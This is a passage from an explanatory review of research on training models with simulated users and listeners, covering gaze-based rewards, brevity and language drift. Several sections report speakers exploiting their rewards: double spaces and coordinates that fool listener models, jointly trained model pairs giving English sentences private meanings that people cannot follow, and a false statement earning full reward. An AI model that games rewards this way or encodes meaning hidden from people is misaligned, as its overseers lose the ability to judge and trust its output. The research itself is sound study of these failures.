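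Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's average score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people held writing conversations with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn, they preferred this assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time.

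The poor result for role-playing is hard to reconcile with *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing user and whose study Suh and colleagues based theirs on. Different rewards may explain the discrepancy. *CollabLLM* scored documents against a target text and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues used AI judges' ratings of the conversation. A more capable role-player didn't help, but a larger model fine-tuned on real messages did.

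More realistic users didn't fix over-elaboration either. Participants described the better assistant as personal and attentive, but some found its replies too long, and it tended to lose when they wanted something short. People valued the original model's greater concision for short pieces.

Simulated users tend to be cooperative, orderly and easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same kinds of task and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. If a simulated user also supplies the reward, it may not penalize a needless question or a rambling answer that would annoy a person.

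Making simulated users less forthcoming is not enough to fix this. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports training an assistant on simulated users' messages with part of each message removed. The assistant served users who say little no better than one trained with fully informative users. The reward depended on the removed information, so the assistant may have had little chance to learn what to do without it.

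Training a model to ask questions can also lead it to ask when no question is needed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open model trained partly on tasks in which simulated customers held back information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The developers added two AI graders to the reward. One penalised needless content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised replies that withheld an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The developers set the strength of each penalty by how often the grader's judgements matched human labels, and the unnecessary questions became less common.

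The same developers also subtracted a length penalty because their AI judge favored longer answers, and they collected new human ratings every two weeks. Early in training, people's overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything relevant. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A judge fitted only to the early ratings could have kept rewarding extra coverage after people stopped wanting it.

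For this part of the training, Reflection AI kept only the user's first message from each conversation and had the judge compare the model's reply with a fixed alternative. The graders could discourage needless questions, but the judge had no later turns showing what a useful question would have led to.

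## Rewards from a simulated listener in place of a judge

An AI model can also supply feedback by acting as a listener instead of a judge. If the listener model reads "the mug on the left" and points to the wrong mug, the description has failed, even if a judge would have rated it highly. Rewarding the speaker when the listener picks the right object means that the reward no longer depends on a judge's preferences, including any preference for detail. *Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) used a listener model as a stand-in for people, to make unhelpful words less probable. Later researchers applied the idea to large vision-language models.

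### Training on the listener's success

In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a simulated room with three balls. One ball, the target, looks blue to the speaker, but all three look red to the listener, so the speaker has to describe where the target is. LLaVA-1.5 described the target in 200 scenes, and either people or LLaVA-1.5 used each description to pick a ball.

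The researchers trained the speaker on these picks in several ways. In one, a description earned 1 if the listener picked the target and 0 otherwise. Another also made use of wrong picks. If the listener picked the wrong ball, the description evidently suited that ball better, so training made the speaker more likely to use those words for that ball than for the target. The table gives success with human listeners in 195 new scenes.

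| Speaker | Target found (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Successes only, model as listener | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Successes only, people as listeners | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Successes and mistakes, model as listener | 66.7 | 19.8 |
| Successes and mistakes, people as listeners | 69.2 | 15.6 |
| People | 91.3 | 15.8 |

On a larger test of 1,375 scenes, the best version raised success from 58.9% to 69.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.1%. None of the rewards penalised length, yet every trained version used fewer words. Training on the model's picks led to shorter descriptions than training on people's picks in one comparison and longer ones in the other, so the AI listener didn't consistently make descriptions longer. Comparing the human and AI listeners slightly favours people, because three people judged each description and the model judged it once.

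In *COGEN*, Gul and Artzi (2024) trained a model on thousands of games with human partners. One player described one of ten abstract shapes, and the other guessed which it was. The model received a reward of +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, whichever role it was playing. Over four rounds of play and retraining, people's success rate at guessing from the model's descriptions rose from 52.0% to 78.1%, and the model's success rate as a guesser rose from 53.3% to 72.8%. The model's descriptions became shorter, as people's did over the same period.

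The human partners cost $12,980 across all versions of the experiment, which is one reason to simulate them. A single reward for a whole description also gives little information about which words helped. If a listener identifies a mug from a 20-word description, every word gets the same credit, including the 18 the listener didn't need.

### A listener that imitates eye movements

People start looking for an object before a speaker has finished describing it. Someone who hears "the red mug on the left" may look towards something red after the second word and settle on the mug after the last. Any further words bring the listener's gaze no closer to it. Wright and Suhr used this behaviour to estimate which words in a description were useful.

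Their data came from *Look Hear*, in which Mondal, Ahn and colleagues (2024) played referring expressions to 220 people and tracked their eyes as they searched photographs for the object. The dataset has 19,738 recordings covering 2,094 pairs of images and expressions. It includes the time each word was spoken, so Wright and Suhr could match words with the places where people looked. They trained a copy of Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict where a listener would look after each word. On recordings not used in training, the predicted gaze ended on the target 84.4% of the time.

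The speaker was another copy of Molmo. It received a photograph with a red box around the target object, along with one of Ma and colleagues' prompts for a brief description. From this description, the gaze model estimated a gaze path starting at a random point outside the target. Wright and Suhr tried four ways to turn this path into a reward for each word. In the formulas, b is the target's box, g(t) is the estimated gaze after word t, d is the distance from the gaze to the box, and g(0) is the starting point.

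| Reward | Value for word t |
|---|---|
| Final hit | 1 if the last gaze point is in b, otherwise 0 |
| Any hit | 1 if any gaze point is in b, otherwise 0 |
| First hit | 1 for words up to the one that first brings the gaze into b, and for the stop symbol; 0 for later words, and for every word if the gaze never enters b |
| Progress | [d(g(t−1)) − d(g(t))] ÷ d(g(0)) |

Suppose the gaze starts 10 cm from the red mug. "Red" moves it to the red plate, 4 cm from the mug, and gets a progress reward of 0.6. "Mug" moves it to the red mug and gets 0.4. "With a handle" doesn't move it and gets 0. If another word then moved the gaze to the blue mug, 5 cm from the red one, that word would get −0.5. Under the any-hit reward, each of the five words in "red mug with a handle" would get 1.

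The progress rewards in a phrase add up to 1 whenever the gaze ends on the target, so the total doesn't favour short phrases. The pressure to be brief comes from applying each word's reward to that word alone. Wright and Suhr did this with REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning:

change to the model ∝ (reward for word t − β × drift) × gradient of log π(word t | image, box, earlier words)

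The gradient is the direction of change that would make the word more probable in that position. A positive reward moves the model in that direction, and a negative reward moves it the opposite way. As in ordinary preference training, β limits drift from the starting model. The researchers also added a small bonus for varied wording and rescaled the rewards in each batch to run from −1 to 1. Under the first-hit reward, this rescaling turns a zero into −1, so the speaker is penalized for every word after the gaze reaches the target.

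For comparison, they trained other speakers with the original Molmo as the listener. This listener predicts which object the speaker means by pointing to it, without imitating eye movements. It pointed either once after the whole description or after every word, so it could supply the same kinds of reward.

### Results with human listeners

Wright and Suhr tested the speakers on 200 pictures from each of four sets. Two sets came from RefCOCO, one with people as targets and one with other objects. The other two came from RefOI, one with similar objects near the target and one without. About 600 participants (the paper gives both 586 and 633) heard the descriptions in a synthetic voice and clicked on the object. Three people heard each description, which counted as successful if at least two of them clicked on the target.

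| Listener in training | Reward | Words | Target found (%) | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained speaker) | – | 15.4 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary | Final hit | 18.1 | 86.0 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary | Any hit | 24.4 | 85.0 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary | First hit | 2.0 | 66.8 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | Progress | 4.4 | 73.9 | 5.0 |
| Gaze | Final hit | 11.0 | 77.7 | 8.3 |
| Gaze | Any hit | 9.5 | 80.0 | 7.0 |
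| Gaze | First hit | 4.2 | 73.3 | 4.9 |
| Gaze | Progress | 4.0 | 75.5 | 5.1 |
| People (no training) | – | 3.4 | 92.5 | 3.9 |

With the ordinary listener, rewarding only final success raised the descriptions' success rate by almost 11 points and made them nearly three words longer. The speech act model predicts something similar when the speaker isn't penalized for using more words. Rewarding any hit along the way made descriptions longer still, with no gain in success. The progress reward with the gaze listener cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0 and left success almost unchanged.

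One test picture shows a man in a pink shirt, whom the speakers described as follows.

| Speaker | Description |
|---|---|
| Untrained | "Man in pink shirt with short brown hair, looking left." |
| Ordinary listener, final hit | "Man in pink shirt, short brown hair, looking left, right hand raised to chin." |
| Gaze listener, any hit | "Man wearing pink shirt and gray pants." |
| Gaze listener, progress | "Man in pink shirt." |
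| Person | "pink shirt" |

The speaker trained with the ordinary listener and the any-hit reward used 22 words and mentioned the trousers, the man's position and a hand raised to his chin. It called this the left hand, while the final-hit speaker called it the right. A reward for finding the man doesn't penalise a mistake about his hand if the listener has already identified him by his shirt.

Listeners also took longer to find the target from long descriptions, needing 11.3 seconds with the 24-word ones, more than twice as long as with the 4-word ones. They clicked before the recording had finished in 45% of trials with the longest descriptions, compared with 6% for descriptions from the gaze listener's progress-trained speaker, so they had often heard enough before the end.

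No version of the speaker matched people on both success and length. The most successful version used five times as many words as people and still failed almost twice as often. The versions that were nearly as brief as people failed about a quarter of the time or more.

### How much the gaze adds

Wright and Suhr attribute the shorter descriptions to learning from the process of understanding instead of only its outcome. Their results support this, but the listener doesn't need to imitate human gaze. A speaker trained with the same progress reward from the ordinary listener averaged 4.4 words and 73.9% success, and described the man with the same four words. The gaze listener's 1.6-point advantage is small enough to be chance.

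The speaker trained with the ordinary listener also put double spaces in 53% of its phrases, sometimes in the middle of a word, which garbled the synthetic speech. Participants asked to see the text in 9% of its trials, compared with 4% for the speaker trained on gaze. Removing the extra spaces before playing the phrases might have eliminated the difference between the two speakers.

Gaze made more difference with the other rewards. Under the any-hit reward, it cut the average description from 24.4 words to 9.5, though success also fell by five points. Under the first-hit reward, it kept phrases from becoming too short. The ordinary listener could often guess the target after a word or two, so the speaker trained with it learned to say "Man" for the man in pink.

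The gaze listener was trained on short human phrases, which alone could have made it favour short descriptions. To check this, Wright and Suhr trained another listener on the same recordings to predict only where people's eyes ended up. Rewarding final success with this listener produced descriptions of about 21 words, so the brevity must depend partly on predicting the gaze at each word. One possible reason is that the estimated gaze often left the target after reaching it, so a speaker that keeps talking risks a lower reward when the reward depends on the final position. This can't explain the shorter descriptions under the any-hit reward, which isn't reduced when the gaze leaves the target.

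They also tested two simpler ways to shorten descriptions, using another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the listener in the test instead of people.

| Speaker | Words | Target found by Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.4 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary listener, final hit | 19.7 | 61.9 |
| Ordinary listener, final hit, with a length penalty | 9.5 | 61.1 |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 8.9 | 51.8 |
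| Gaze listener, progress | 4.9 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuned on about 88 human phrases | 3.3 | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuned on about 8,800 human phrases | 3.3 | 64.4 |
| People | 3.5 | 89.0 |

A fixed penalty for each word halved the length of the descriptions and lowered success by less than one point. Fine-tuning on just 88 human phrases produced a speaker that was briefer and more successful than any trained on gaze. Adding the progress reward afterwards lowered its success to 55.2%. The phrases came from RefCOCO, as did half of the test, which gave this speaker an advantage. Even so, a developer who already has human descriptions of the right kind has little reason to simulate a listener just to make a model brief.

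The gains also did not carry over reliably to other speakers. With the gaze listener and the progress reward, LLaVA-1.5's success fell from 28.3% to 20.5%, and PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged less than one word per description. Wright and Suhr kept the training settings they had chosen for Molmo, so different settings might work better for these models. PaliGemma is an exception to the pattern that rewarding success lengthens descriptions. With the ordinary listener and the final-hit reward, its average description shrank from 3.1 words to 1.6, while its success rose from 31.8% to 42.9%.

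### Whether the short phrases fit the scene

Comparing the two RefOI test sets helps to show whether the speakers adapted their descriptions to the scene.

| Speaker | Words, target alone | Words, similar objects | Found (%), target alone | Found (%), similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.4 | 5.0 | 93.5 | 84.8 |
| Untrained | 15.6 | 17.0 | 88.3 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary listener, final hit | 18.7 | 18.4 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
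| Ordinary listener, progress | 4.5 | 4.2 | 88.3 | 59.0 |
| Gaze listener, progress | 3.9 | 3.6 | 90.3 | 64.3 |

People used one or two words when the target was alone and about five when something similar was nearby. The speaker trained on gaze used about four words in both cases, so it said more than listeners needed in the simple pictures and often too little in the crowded ones. Its average of 4.0 words is close to the human average of 3.4 mostly because these differences cancel out. The training taught it to be brief, but these lengths give no evidence that it learned to adjust to the picture.

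The results on word choice are more encouraging. Wright and Suhr sorted the descriptions by whether they used words for position, such as "left", or for attributes, such as "pink". The speaker trained on the gaze listener's progress was the only model that relied mostly on position, as people do. It described a bowl of sauce only as "Bottom-left", while a person said "bowl on bottom left". The untrained model had also described the bowl's colour, border and contents.

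This speaker's brevity made it less clear. When one of the researchers checked 50 pictures, its phrases were more often ambiguous than the untrained model's. Unnecessary words fell from 13.4 per description to 3.3, which is still surprisingly high for phrases that average about four words.

The progress formula may encourage ambiguity. Suppose two mugs stand 1 cm apart, and the listener's gaze starts 10 cm from the red one, which is the target. If the speaker says "mug" and the gaze lands on the blue mug, the word earns 0.9 because it removed 9 of the 10 centimetres. The listener still doesn't know which mug to pick up, but adding "red" can earn only the remaining 0.1. A reward based on the listener's chance of choosing the right object would give much more credit for "red".

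### Cues that people do not share

A listener model can also succeed for reasons that don't apply to people. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker and a listener together to identify one of two cartoon scenes. When the pair learned from task rewards alone, the listener chose correctly 98% of the time, but people given the same messages were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

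A speaker and listener trained together can give sentences private meanings even when the speaker uses only English written by people. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the listener picked the right one. The two models had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference, perhaps the colour of the hat. A judge who checked the captions for grammar and truth would have found nothing wrong. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose captions, the trained listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed how both models processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

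*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) also found that the language of a pair of translation models drifted dramatically when they were fine-tuned on task rewards alone. More recent models can depart from ordinary usage without any fine-tuning. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues told pairs of models to invent concise wording for a set of images, and models outside the pair understood that wording less well.

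Models may share cues even if they haven't been trained to cooperate. In Tang and colleagues' randomly arranged scenes, a listener model called Groma found the right ball from untrained LLaVA-1.5's descriptions 61.9% of the time, while people found it 55.2% of the time. With human descriptions, Groma found it 64.3% of the time and people 90.2%. A developer who relied on Groma would have greatly underestimated how much worse LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were than human ones.

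Keeping the listener fixed during training reduces the risk, because the speaker and listener can't change their usage together. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a speaker's success with a fixed listener trained beforehand on human captions was a useful predictor of its success with people. But a speaker can still exploit the fixed listener's weaknesses. One speaker trained this way succeeded 93% of the time with the fixed listener but 86% with people.

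Wright and Suhr's listeners were also fixed, and their speakers still learned to exploit them. The researchers suspect that the double spaces gave the ordinary listener extra chances to find the target without adding any meaning. With the first-hit reward, a few descriptions consisted only of coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people can't easily use. Without the drift penalty, the speaker trained with the gaze listener's first-hit reward got a higher reward late in training, but its phrases shrank to one or two tokens and it did worse on the tests.

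These problems make it risky to choose a speaker by its success with another model. After first-hit training with the gaze listener, the speaker helped Qwen find the target more often (54.2%, up from 45.7%) and had the best combined result for length and success in the main automated comparison. However, people found the target slightly less often with this speaker than with the untrained model.

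Adding human language to the training data can limit drift. When a person described a shape and the model guessed it correctly, Gul and Artzi used the person's description to train the model as a speaker. They also had the model check possible descriptions by acting as its own listener. Without either method, the model's wording moved away from human usage as training went on. With both, it moved closer, though its vocabulary remained narrower than people's.

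### Conversation without a bounding box

Gul and Artzi chose their game partly because success is easy to measure. Most conversations don't directly show whether the listener has understood, but some have a result that a computer can check. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, trained a system to give instructions by comparing what people did with what the system had meant them to do. An assistant that explains how to change a phone setting could learn similarly from whether a simulated user changes the right one.

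The progress reward could also be adapted to longer answers. Eye movements would be less informative in a text chat, because they reflect how someone reads the words and not which object they think the words refer to. But a developer could stop the answer after each sentence and have a simulated reader attempt the task:

reward for a sentence = reader's chance of success after it − reader's chance of success before it

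If someone asks when the pharmacy closes, "We close at six" would earn almost all the available reward, and a paragraph about the pharmacy's services would earn nothing. Success is harder to define for the question about a new medicine. It might mean taking the right dose, avoiding alcohol and recognising a dangerous side effect, but someone has to decide what belongs on that list. If an AI judge writes the list and includes every detail that might matter, the reward will again reflect the judge's preference for thoroughness.

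The simulated listener would also have to use the rest of the conversation, which the models Tan and colleagues tested could do to some extent. A listener that failed to connect a basket's short label with its earlier description would reward the speaker for repeating the full description.

Rewarding immediate progress, like judging single replies, would give no credit to a question such as "Which appliance is it?" Neither Tang and colleagues nor Wright and Suhr let the listener reply. If it could, the reward would need to include later turns, as *CollabLLM*'s does. Even then, "I see" might never be rewarded, although it helps to keep a conversation going.

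A statement can also help the listener succeed without being true. A listener model would give the full reward to the mushroom guide's false but helpful "Spots are +2", whereas factual checks like RLAIF-V's would penalise it.
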